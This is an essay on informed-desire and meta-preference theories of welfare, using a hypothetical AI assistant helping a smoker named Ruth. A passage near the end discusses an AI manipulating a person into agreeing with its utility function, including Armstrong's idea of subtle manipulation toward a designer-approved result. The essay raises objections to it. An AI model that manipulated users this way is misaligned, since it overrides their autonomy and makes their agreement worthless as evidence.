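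Rosati's version of the argument concerns character more than memory. Norlin (1995), a review of Rosati's article, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing a way of life. Someone can try liquorice and then peach without becoming a different sort of person. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness require different sensibilities. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that they would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

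Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gwern collects several other replies. Gerald Beaulieu argues that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate conflicting points of view. Anton Tupa doubts that judging a life well requires adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Stephen Campbell has the adviser compare lives two at a time and accepts a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, since people compare flavours of ice cream in much the same way. Gwern's own objection is that the argument assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake, a standard no ethical system could meet.

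How much an adviser's imperfections matter depends on what the adviser is for. An imperfect adviser is still worth consulting if informed preferences are only evidence of Ruth's good, but if they are supposed to constitute her good, an adviser with a distorted view of some lives will make the wrong things good for her. In his 2009 article, Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it fails to give an accurate picture of the options, but he still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available, despite his earlier attack on them. Rosati has not softened her position in the same way, and later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject any desire theory of welfare.

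Another possibility is to require less information. Norlin suggests that "full" could mean everything that the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept a theory of that kind. Bernard Williams, who gave a related account of reasons, mainly required the person to have no false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate powers of imagination. Ruth's assistant needs her to have an accurate view of the next few years with and without the Friday packet, but it doesn't need to compare every life she might lead. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments give no reason to think such an accurate view is impossible.

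Sometimes there may also be no answer to which of two lives is better. A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we can conclude that neither is better for that person. This is sensible for careers or marriages, but it means an assistant using the procedure must be able to return no verdict.

### Whether the improved person still speaks for the original

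Rosati's second argument would apply even if the perfect adviser were possible. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser who has changed enough may care about other things. In Norlin's summary, someone habitually upsets their friends by pointing out the friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy, which the actual person lacks, to understand how the friends feel, and may then wish that the person would stop. But the person may care no more about this wish than someone who hates chocolate would care that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of them wants the chocolate pie.

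The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has taken this worry much further. Literally having full information would require a mind vastly larger than a human one, so he imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, which he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, although probably not conscious, and that the concepts needed to explain it properly won't fit in a human head. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He is drawn to the puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

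By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he had the same enhancement. But this agreement can't show that the change was an improvement, because a victim of brainwashing also agrees with the brainwasher afterwards. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding to put down a sick dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that developed from that dog. It seems odd to give such a mind much authority over what the dog really wants, and it is hard to say why the human case should be different.

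Rosati herself gives part of an answer. According to Shemmer, she allows that the informed adviser need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better view. Rosati also makes a related complaint, that the theory identifies people with their current motivations and ignores their ideals about what sort of person to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that those ideals are among a person's motivations. An adviser with more empathy than Ruth would not be a stranger to her if she had long wished to be more considerate.

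Norlin treats whether people would care what their advisers wanted as an empirical question, and for small improvements we can roughly see how to answer it. We could tell Ruth what light smoking does to the heart and see whether she accepts her informed preference as her own. Galaxy Joe could never pass such a test, because he can't explain his reasons to anyone who would be asked to accept his preferences. This favours modest improvements over large ones, at least where the person has to live with the result.

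A small amount of information can also change people in strange ways. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a case in which learning all the facts about snails somehow makes people want to count blades of grass for its own sake. A participant in the discussion compared this to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection about learning too much about people's insides. Someone who vividly imagined the digestion of everyone at the table might lose the wish to dine in company, but few of us would conclude that dining in company had been bad for them all along.

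The participant offered two replies on behalf of full-information theories. A defender could accept that grass-counting would be good for such people and add that we have little reason to think we are like them. Alternatively, the informed person might form other desires that opposed the new one, knowing how oddly it arose. The post's author wanted a stricter rule, under which a new desire counts only if it is a *rational* consequence of the information and not merely a natural one. That rule would exclude the snails, but Railton's procedure can't apply it. The only rationality the procedure adds concerns means, so it can't distinguish a rational change of ends from an accidental one.

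### Conflicts that the facts leave open

Suppose the assistant has corrected Ruth's belief about light smoking. She may now lose interest in the evening cigarettes. The cigarette she smokes with her brother is a harder choice, since she must weigh a small risk to her health against the only real conversation they have. More facts could still help. If he would talk just as freely over tea, the conflict disappears. Otherwise, the remaining question is how much she cares about each thing, and she may not have settled this.

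Information can even make a conflict more obvious without resolving it. In Bykvist's example in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, you are thinking of getting married and know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. You aren't missing any information about your future preferences, but they provide no stable standard for deciding because each choice leads you to prefer the other.

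Smith's theory was the most ambitious attempt to go further. He argued that deliberation could criticise people's basic desires by asking whether they formed a coherent and unified set, and that fully rational people would all come to want the same things for anyone in a given situation. If so, Ruth's conflict would have a single answer. *Swimming Upstream* argues that his analysis of reasons in terms of full rationality fails, and Smith has since revised part of his theory. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier answer to whether and why basic desires are open to reasoned criticism was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

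### Whether a subjectivist should idealise at all

Enoch's comparison with the watch raised the question of why anyone who thinks that desires make things good would want to improve the desires first. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those desires lead to hopeless verdicts about what is good. Idealised desires lead to better verdicts, but the only good reasons for preferring them assume that something other than desire makes the verdicts correct.

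Enoch thinks that giving better verdicts is not enough to justify idealisation, because one could invent many theories that give the same verdicts. He also thinks it is not enough that idealisation matches how people ordinarily think. David Lewis had pointed out that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch accepts this but says the best explanation is that we believe, perhaps falsely, that values exist independently of us and that imagination helps us detect them.

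Sobel answers that authority belongs to desires formed with an accurate understanding of the option, because a desire based on a mistake may not really be for that option. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In a sense, she wants the marriage she imagines rather than this one. If a theory says that getting what you want is good for you, it seems fair to check that the option really is what you want.

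Sobel also denies that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default. Enoch thinks a person's good has to engage the person as they are, and that an idealised stranger's desires might not. But people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. A visitor to a new town asks the locals where to eat without worrying that the resulting desire won't be their own. People do feel alienated from some of their actual desires, as Ruth does from her craving. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

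Eden Lin denies that subjectivists about welfare must say that what benefits you is getting what you would want if fully informed or fully rational (Lin 2021, in *Philosopher Spotlight*, summarising a 2019 article). Several of the standard cases look manageable without that claim. In an example of Williams's, a man wants to drink the liquid in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. He wants the liquid only as a means to drinking gin, so the petrol can be bad for him on a theory, such as Donald Hubin's, that counts only what people want for its own sake. In another case, someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it. A subjectivist can count the liking they will actually have while eating it, without consulting an imaginary, better-informed self.

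Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that preferences people have lowered to fit hard circumstances count against idealising, although they are usually thought to be a stronger reason for it. Lemaire holds that it is a mistake to use ideal conditions to erase or replace the attitudes of people living under oppression, and that a subjectivism without such conditions can still explain why their well-being shouldn't depend only on satisfying those attitudes.

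This approach suggests a simpler design for Ruth's assistant. It would leave her ends alone, find out the facts itself, and choose the best means to those ends, without simulating an informed Ruth. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* makes the same suggestion about Railton's account. If the improved person has only more information and better reasoning about means, we could skip that person and ask what would best fulfil the actual person's ultimate desires.

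But somebody still has to separate Ruth's ultimate desires from her desires for means, and people are often unsure which is which. She may smoke in the evening because she likes smoking, or because it gets her out of the house for ten minutes. Enoch would also ask Hubin, as he asked those who idealise, why only some actual desires should count. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides in this debate have overlooked how many purposes idealisation can serve in a theory. He holds that subjectivism requires some idealisation, but not the sort most subjectivists have used. Lin ultimately isn't a subjectivist. He thinks nearly all existing subjectivist theories have implausible implications for the well-being of newborn babies.

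### The same dispute in economics

Economists also had reason to distrust actual choices once experiments showed that people choose differently when only the time of day or the layout of a shelf changes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess welfare from choices despite this inconsistency. They describe a choice situation by the set of options, *X*, and the surrounding conditions, *d*, which include anything that may affect the choice without affecting what the person gets. One option, *x*, is unambiguously better for the person than another, *y*, if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

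This rule settles little on its own. Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. Because he sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, neither is unambiguously better for him. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the economist to discard situations where there is evidence that the person processed information badly. Their clearest example is the American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right, since nobody would infer that the visitor preferred being hit.

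They had already applied a similar idea to addiction. In their 2004 model, cues such as the smell of smoke can shift an addict from a "cold" state into a "hot" one, in which the addict takes the drug regardless of their underlying preferences. An economist using this model would judge Ruth's welfare by her cold-state preferences. If a cue had triggered her Friday order, the economist would not treat the order as evidence of what is good for her.

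Infante et al. object that we can call a choice an error only by comparing it with a preference it failed to serve. On their reading, behavioural economists who purify preferences in this way picture a rational agent with consistent preferences inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed in behaviour. Psychology offers no evidence for this inner agent. Psychologists explain choices by attention, memory and feeling, which operate as much in good choices as in bad ones. As the SuperReasoner case suggested, removing the unwanted influences may leave no consistent preferences.

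Bernheim and Rangel have a partial defence, because they define their relation by choices and don't require it to rank every pair. If Joe still followed the display after the economist had discarded every suspect situation, they could say that neither dish was better for him. But they still need a way to decide which situations are suspect.

Bernheim later gave a narrower account, in which a choice is a mistake only if the person has misunderstood the options and would choose differently with a correct understanding of them. This is close to Sobel's idea that a desire should be for the option as it really is, and it doesn't assume that people have a rational agent hidden inside them. It would let the assistant discount the orders Ruth placed because she thought light smoking was harmless, but not an order she placed during a craving if she knew exactly what she was buying and what it would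 do to her.

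## How much weight to give meta-preferences

Suppose Ruth knows what light smoking does to the heart but orders a packet of cigarettes one evening during a craving. She has also said that she wishes she didn't want cigarettes. This wish is about the craving itself, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give it against a desire that is stronger at the time.

### Frankfurt's addicts and Watson's objection

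*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) separates two ways of wanting a desire. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand the patients better, without wanting to take it. This is a second-order desire. It would be a *second-order volition* if the doctor also wanted the craving to lead to action. The same distinction applies to Ruth's wish. She may want the cravings to stop, or she may only want not to act on them, in which case a locked cupboard would be enough.

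Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are all irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins. (Frankfurt calls anyone without second-order volitions a wanton, including animals and small children. A wanton can reason about how to get something, but never about whether to want it.) The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. All three take the drug, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of their behaviour. Yet the unwilling addict can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided with his desire to refrain.

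This explains why a designer might give meta-preferences some authority over cravings. But Frankfurt was trying to explain free will and what makes someone a person, and he didn't claim that second-order volitions are wise. He says in a footnote that people may form them without serious thought about what is at stake. He also mentions people who act kindly when they intend to be nasty. A designer would need a further argument to use the theory to decide what Ruth should get.

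Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, doubts that being higher-order is enough to give a desire authority. A second-order volition is itself just a desire, so it is one more desire in the conflict. If Ruth's wish not to want cigarettes has authority because a third-order desire supports it, we can ask the same question about that desire. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that people can end it by committing decisively to one desire. For example, someone who wholeheartedly wants to concentrate on their work need not ask whether they want to want to. Watson finds this arbitrary, since refusing to consider the next level gives no authority to the present one. And if commitment is what matters, people could commit directly to a course of action, without any higher-order desires.

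Watson relies instead on a distinction between desiring and valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good and defensible life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. People usually ask what is worth doing, and rarely ask which desires they want to be moved by. If Ruth concludes that her health matters more than an evening smoke, she has the same reason both to skip the cigarette and to want not to act on her craving. On this view, her meta-preference matters because it reflects what she values.

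The assistant should therefore ask why Ruth wants to quit. Watson describes someone who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong and recoils from it despite seeing no justification for staying married. The aversion sounds like a moral judgement, but it comes only from upbringing, and Watson does not count it among the person's values. A meta-preference could have the same origin. If Ruth says she wants to quit only because everyone says she should, her wish deserves less weight than if she has reasons of her own.

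Asking for reasons won't always produce a clear answer. Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a worked-out conception of the good life. A desire can also change a person's judgement while it lasts. Ruth might sincerely think an evening cigarette is worth it, but only while she craves one.

### Ranking one's own preferences

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed in 1974 how to describe such conflicts in the ordinary language of preference. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining, yet prefer having the opposite preference. With the preferred item on the left of each sign, this is

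*smoke* > *abstain*

(*abstain* > *smoke*) > (*smoke* > *abstain*)

The first line compares two actions and the second compares two states of mind, so they don't contradict each other. A procedure that only makes Ruth's preferences about actions consistent would not resolve the conflict between them.

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen complains that economists expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral opinions and actual choices all at once. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen says, "must be a bit of a fool". As a remedy, his *Rational Fools* (1977) proposes a *meta-ranking*, which ranks whole rankings. Silva-Leander's *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011) later formalised part of Sen's criticism.

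A meta-ranking can give the assistant more information than a single wish. Suppose Ruth would most like to be someone who enjoys smoking only with her brother, then someone who never enjoys it, and last someone who enjoys it at any time. Unlike "I wish I didn't want cigarettes", this ranking shows the assistant that she would rather lose all pleasure in smoking than keep the evening craving, but that losing it all is not her first choice.

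Jeffrey and Sen describe preferences about preferences without letting them override other preferences. David Lewis went further and identified valuing something with desiring to desire it. In Lewis's example, a thoughtful addict desires a drugged high but does not desire to desire it, and so does not value it. Frankfurt's doctor looks like a counterexample, since the doctor wants to crave a drug but does not value it. One could reply that the doctor wants the craving only as a means of helping patients, and that valuing requires wanting a desire for its own sake. This answers the counterexample, but Watson would still ask why a second-order desire should determine what someone values.

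The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks neither level should win automatically. When they conflict, a person has reason to bring them into line by changing either one. Stanovich calls this *rational integration*, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, and compares it to repairing a ship at sea, where the sailors have to stand on some planks while they replace others. Ruth could take her wish to quit for granted while she works on the craving, or take her enjoyment of smoking with her brother for granted while she questions the wish. This is good advice for Ruth, but the assistant can't use it to choose what to order while she is still deciding.

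### Armstrong's synthesis

Armstrong's first answer was that higher levels overrule lower ones. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he starts with the preferences that a person's choices reveal and subtracts a bias term, which the person's higher-order preferences determine entirely. His example is the principle that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third option that the person doesn't take. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, offered apple or blueberry pie, supposedly ordered apple, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. Most people would rather not choose like that. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake also breaks the principle, because they would have taken a smaller slice if the largest had already gone. A third-level preference for good manners can overrule the second-level principle in the guest's case.

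Armstrong saw a problem with this rule. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if it makes them much less imaginative. He thought the levels should perhaps be weighed against each other, but didn't know how.

*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) contains Armstrong's first detailed method for turning a person's inconsistent preferences into a utility function. He aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. The result must not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it, unless the person's other values strongly conflict with that value. He wants a utility function because it is less likely than a set of inconsistent preferences to change under pressure from events, as he explains in *A theory of human values*.

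The method begins with statements that the person might accept, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". The AI gives each statement a weight and adds up what the statements favour:

Θ = Σᵣ max(0, Σᵥ *Ŵ*(*v*) × *θ*(*v*, *r*)) × *r*

Here Θ is the resulting utility function. Each *r* is a reward function that scores how far a particular thing, such as eating bacon, is achieved. Each *v* is one of the person's values, and *θ*(*v*, *r*) measures how far *v* rejects or endorses *r*, from −1 to 1. *Ŵ*(*v*) is the weight of *v* after other values have raised or lowered it. The inner sum, Σᵥ, adds up all the values' support for one reward, and the outer sum, Σᵣ, combines the rewards.

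The max(0, …) prevents a reward's total weight from becoming negative. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" rejects slimness as a goal but doesn't want to be fat, so the statement can lower the weight on slimness no further than zero. A person who did want to be fat would endorse the opposite reward, −*r*, which is a separate term in the sum.

Meta-preferences enter through *Ŵ*. The AI puts all the values in some order and works through them, adjusting each according to the ones before it:

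*W*₁(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σᵤ *W*₁(*u*) × *θ*(*u*, *v*))

*W*(*v*) is the weight of the value *v* before any adjustment, and *W*₁(*v*) is its weight after adjustment in this order. Each *u* is a value that comes before *v* in the order, and *θ*(*u*, *v*) is how far *u* endorses or rejects *v*. *Ŵ*(*v*) is the average of *W*₁(*v*) over all possible orders.

For example, suppose the liking for bacon has a weight of 40 and the wish to keep slim has a weight of 30. A third value, "short-term pleasures matter less", has a weight of 10 and completely rejects the liking for bacon. In half of the orders, it comes first and reduces the liking to 30. In the other half, it comes too late and leaves the liking at 40. The average is 35, so bacon still counts for more than slimness. If the third value had a weight of 60, the liking would be 0 in half of the orders and 40 in the rest. The average would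 then be 20, and slimness would count for more.

However, even the strongest single meta-preference cannot reduce the liking below 20, because it has no effect in half of the orders. This is a serious weakness when the desire is an addict's craving. The result also depends on how the AI records the addict's attitude. If it records the attitude as rejecting the reward itself, rather than the value that endorses the reward, the total is 40 − 60 = −20, which the formula raises to 0, and the craving disappears.

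Armstrong's later version avoids this by ordering the values by level. Each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it, so the AI can start at the top and work down. A meta-preference with a weight of 60 would then cancel the liking for bacon, while one with a weight of 10 would reduce it to 30. The order determines which adjustments the AI makes first, but a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. For example, Armstrong says that a vague wish to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person, or empathy for an enemy. A preference's level shows only what it is about, so the AI needs the weight to tell how much the person cares about it. Letting the vague wish cancel the love would sacrifice something the person cares about deeply to satisfy a wish that hardly matters to them.

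The two versions also measure the initial weights differently. In 2018, *W*(*v*) was an average over imagined futures in which the person had thought about *v* without undue influence from the AI, with each day counting 0.1% less than the day before. In Armstrong's example, a dieter values self-discipline now but will predictably give up as the diet gets unpleasant and then accept their weaknesses, so the AI would give slimness a low weight. Armstrong says this anticipates moral learning, and for the dieter it may. But an unwilling addict may also eventually stop fighting and accept the drug, and the same calculation would then discount his resistance because it was going to fail. The later version uses the person's preferences at or near the present, measured with one-step hypotheticals, which seems better for the addict.

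Before the AI can add partial preferences, it also has to turn them into preferences that cover every situation. Armstrong suggests grouping similar ones and generalising from each group, so that a fear of one dark alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft. Meta-preferences can also help with this. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and the AI can use that idea to sort their preferences. When preferences conflict, adding them often leads to a compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous urges could do charity work and play violent online games.

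People may have preferences about the synthesis itself, such as wanting higher levels to count for more, or wanting simple principles. In two further steps, the AI combines these preferences by the standard method, then uses the result to change that method. Armstrong admits that the starting method is somewhat arbitrary. He doubts that many people have strong opinions about it, and suspects that those who do mostly hope to benefit a particular object-level preference.

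The other step concerns *identity preferences*, which are about what sort of person to be. Wanting to understand black holes oneself is an identity preference, whereas wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. Armstrong thinks that identity preferences are more fragile and that adding them up may be wrong. Suppose someone scores 5 for curiosity and 5 for generosity. Changing the scores to 12 and 1 would raise the total from 10 to 13 but almost destroy their generosity. Armstrong therefore suggests a *smooth minimum*, a function that stays close to the lowest score, so that a large gain in one trait can't make up for losing another. This requires a natural zero for each preference, which depends on how the person sees the status quo. Armstrong is also less willing to let a meta-preference eliminate an identity preference, because an identity preference is a key part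 of who the person is even if they don't endorse it.

### Three rules and two cases

A designer could let meta-preferences always override other preferences, weigh them against other preferences, or ignore them. Armstrong's two methods are versions of the first two rules. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a natural test of all three, but his case favours meta-preferences, so we also need one where the meta-preference seems to be the mistake.

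In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck accepts the local view that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and decides to turn him in. But when he gets the chance, he can't do it. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he believes he is doing wrong. Strictly speaking, Huck's disapproval is a belief about what he ought to do, but suppose he would also like to be rid of his sympathy for Jim.

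| Rule | Unwilling addict | Huckleberry Finn |
|---|---|---|
| The meta-level always wins | Help him abstain | Help him turn Jim in |
| It counts as one weight among others | Help him abstain if his hatred of the craving is strong enough | Help him protect Jim unless his disapproval is strong enough |
| It counts for nothing | Supply the drug if the craving is stronger than his desire to abstain | Help him protect Jim |

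The first rule gives a terrible answer for Huck. The third rule protects Jim, but it treats the unwilling addict exactly like a wanton addict with the same craving and the same desire to abstain. It leaves out the main thing the unwilling addict would want an assistant to know about him.

The second rule can get both cases right, but only with suitable weights. An AI that weighs preferences by what people do will favour both the addict's craving and Huck's sympathy, while one that weighs them by how harshly people condemn themselves may favour neither. If the corresponding weights are equal in the two cases, any rule that considers only levels and weights must treat the addict and Huck alike, so helping the addict abstain and also helping Huck protect Jim would require considering something else.

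One difference is that Huck's disapproval depends on false beliefs, including what his society has taught him about slaves and his expectation of going to hell for helping one. The addict may have an accurate idea of what the drug is doing to him. So it makes sense to correct factual mistakes before giving any weight to meta-preferences. But this won't always be enough, because someone could defend slavery without making any factual mistake.

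Watson's test works better for people who are ashamed of something harmless. He describes a person with a puritan upbringing who feels inhibited about sexual pleasure but judges it worth pursuing. The assistant can discount the inhibition because it conflicts with the person's own judgement. But if Huck were asked in a calm moment, he would probably say he ought to return Jim, so Watson's test seems to give the wrong answer in his case.

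It also helps to look at the person's other preferences. Huck enjoys Jim's company and feels loyal to him, so much of what he cares about supports his sympathy. The unwilling addict's craving may have little support from his other desires, and it threatens many of them. Adding weights partly accounts for this, because friendship and loyalty enter the sum separately. Similarly, Ruth's wish not to want cigarettes could cancel her evening craving but not her desire to smoke with her brother, which her desire to talk to him also supports. This seems to be the best reason to prefer the second rule. It also fits the suggestion in *Desires and Beliefs* (Smith and Sayre-McCord, 2014) that people can identify with something to a greater or lesser degree.

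The weights are hard to measure. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, points out that "a smoker wants to quit" can mean at least three things: that the smoker would take a pill that stopped them smoking, that they have the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or that they would change an AI's code so that it no longer treated smoking as one of their real preferences. Steiner thinks these share a pattern but have no common essence. Ruth could talk about quitting every week and still refuse the pill because it would also spoil her brother's visits. An AI that measured her meta-preference by how she talks would give it far more weight than one that measured it by whether she would take the pill.

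### Ignorant and terrible meta-preferences

People can be wrong about what they would like to want. A man might be sure that he would be better off not caring what his friends think, without knowing how much his friendships depend on his caring. Armstrong recognises that people can be both ignorant and confident in their meta-preferences. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives part of an answer by pointing out that many meta-preferences come with conditions. People want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives them a convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. If the man wants to stop caring only on condition that he keeps his friends, the AI can work out that the condition fails.

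Conditions can also make meta-preferences worse. "If a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it" would let a persuasive theory bypass the limits Armstrong places on persuasion. He hopes such a preference would partly cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. Other people want to keep believing something despite strong evidence against it, unless most of their social group changes its mind. Facts alone can't correct that meta-preference, and its condition has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.

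Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raised a broader version of this worry in the discussion of *A theory of human values*. Armstrong's method uses each person's own meta-preferences to work out what they want, but Wei Dai thinks many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Even meta-preferences that aren't terrible differ from person to person and will probably lead to different conclusions. If some moral truths hold for everyone, those conclusions can't all be right.

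Armstrong replied that in the terrible cases he would give more weight to the person's preferences than to their meta-preferences. That would protect Huck's sympathy, but somebody has to decide which cases are terrible. If the designer decides, the designer's values override the person's wherever the two disagree. If the question is left to the ordinary weighing of the person's other preferences, those preferences may not oppose the bad meta-preference. A cruel man may have no higher-order wish to be kinder and few kind impulses to strengthen. Armstrong accepts that, although his method removes errors of fact, someone who is evil will still have an evil utility function.

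Wei Dai proposes an alternative he calls "metaphilosophical paternalism". Metaphilosophy is the study of how philosophy works and how to do it well. An AI that understood it could help people to reason well about their values, even if this went against their own meta-preferences. Wei Dai thinks this is necessary to avoid a terrible outcome if there are moral truths, and also under some forms of moral relativism. He admits there is only a small hope of finding, in time, a theory of good philosophical reasoning that most philosophically sophisticated people would accept as clearly right. If no such theory is found, he would rather governments and companies coordinated to prevent a race to build AI than have a method like Armstrong's fix people's values too early.

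Armstrong thinks moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, is poorly defined. He notes that some versions allow different moral truths for humans and AIs, and thinks it is not much of a stretch to suppose that they might also differ between people. If strong evidence for moral realism appeared, he would build it into the synthesis or tell people about it and let their preferences adjust. Telling people would not reassure Wei Dai, because people with bad meta-preferences may react badly to good evidence. But paternalism also needs a starting point. Another participant observed that designers must eventually hand over control to some framework or method of reflection that they specified in advance, and it isn't obvious that Armstrong's is further from the right one than the alternatives. A later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argues that researchers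 should remain uncertain about the nature of values because philosophers have not settled it.

Wei Dai would worry less about applying Armstrong's method to someone like William MacAskill, a philosopher who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. But to follow MacAskill's meta-preferences, the AI would apparently have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong suggested simulating MacAskill until he found a good account of philosophical method, or looking for a description he would accept. He conceded that his own system would more likely produce something MacAskill would find untidy and partly ad hoc, though he could see the point of it. That result may be adequate in Armstrong's sense, but it would not give MacAskill what he most wanted from the process.

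Repeatedly acting on meta-preferences creates a different risk. Each change may also alter the meta-preferences that guide the next one, so the end result may preserve little of the original person. Steiner compares this to water flowing downhill, which may stop in a nearby lake (a slightly more consistent version of the same person) or run on to the sea (a dull end state that many different people would reach). Armstrong's synthesis limits this risk by using the meta-preferences the person has around a single point in time, instead of asking what each improved version would want next.

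### Preferences about the synthesis itself

Ordering values by level works only if each meta-preference refers to something below it, but some refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so if it gave extra weight to simple preferences, it would strengthen itself. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could weaken itself. Two preferences can also refer to each other. For example, someone might think that they should ignore their rules in favour of their impulses, and that they should ignore their impulses in favour of their rules, with a weight of 10 for each.

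Armstrong's 2018 method stops any value from endorsing itself directly and handles circles like this one by averaging over the orders in which the preferences can be applied. Whichever preference comes first keeps its weight of 10 and reduces the other to 0, so each ends up with 5. A commenter on the post proposed adjusting all the values at once and repeating this until the weights settle. Here they would never settle, because both would drop to 0, return to 10 once nothing opposed them, and drop to 0 again. The commenter thought this could be a useful sign of a contradiction. Armstrong's averaging always gives an answer, but the equal split comes from the method and doesn't show that the person wants a compromise. In his later version, he leaves self-referring preferences as an unsolved problem.

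A person can also want to agree with the utility function that the AI ends up using. Suppose the AI predicts that Ruth will eventually either stop caring about her resolution to quit, a weight of 0, or give it a weight of 10, with equal probability. It uses the average, 5, which will be wrong in either case. If she also wants to agree with the AI's utility function, the AI can satisfy that preference by manipulating her into giving the resolution a weight of 5. Armstrong noticed this incentive and pointed out that she might object to it.

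A more common attitude is the wish not to be told what one wants. If the AI announced that Ruth really prefers to smoke only with her brother, she might reject the answer just because it came from a machine, even though she had reached the same conclusion herself. Armstrong suggests that the AI can ignore the objection if someone would object equally to every answer, because it gives no reason to choose one over another. If they would object more to some answers, the AI can treat this as one more preference and try to reduce the objection.

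The first half of this argument is incomplete, because an objection that applies equally to every answer may still be a good reason for the AI not to impose any of them, even though it can't help the AI choose between them. Armstrong later suggests that the AI produce a first version and refine it through discussion with the person, so that they are more likely to accept the result. He also considers letting the AI subtly manipulate the person towards accepting a utility function that its designers were confident was safe. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and resist it more, and asked why it couldn't let them change the result. Ruth could also object that if the assistant manipulated her into agreeing, her agreement would no longer be evidence that it had understood her.

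## Balancing principles against judgements about cases

Ruth believes she should do nothing to shorten her life. She also thinks the cigarette with her brother is worth smoking, although she now knows it does her a little harm. She can't act on both. Correcting her beliefs won't help, because she has the facts right, and neither attitude is a meta-preference that might outrank the other. She could give up the principle, add an exception to it, or keep it and turn the cigarette down. An assistant that serves her idealised preferences needs some rule for choosing among these options.

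### How reflective equilibrium works

The best-known method for resolving such conflicts is reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements to fit each other. Nelson Goodman proposed it in the 1950s to explain how we justify logic. We reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up, and we amend a rule if it permits an inference we won't accept. John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

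Rawls starts only from *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well enough informed to judge correctly, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose by the answer. Ruth's conclusion from her afternoon of thought probably qualifies, but an order she placed during a craving doesn't. Considered judgements can be general or particular, so the starting points may include "people should keep their promises" as well as a verdict about one promise.

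Rawls also allows people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues against this with an example. Two principles each give verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly accepts all ten verdicts of one principle, and accepts just one verdict of its rival, but with complete confidence. If this person discards the hesitant judgements before starting, the rival wins because of a single case. Knight would keep every judgement and let the person weigh them. That suits an assistant too, since it can record how sure Ruth is of each judgement instead of deleting the ones she is unsure about.

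In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their existing judgements, making only small corrections. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured and Norman Daniels developed, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories, such as theories of human psychology. Ruth would have to ask why a longer life is worth having, and might decide that she values it for the time it gives her with particular people. Completing the wide method would mean considering every relevant argument, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

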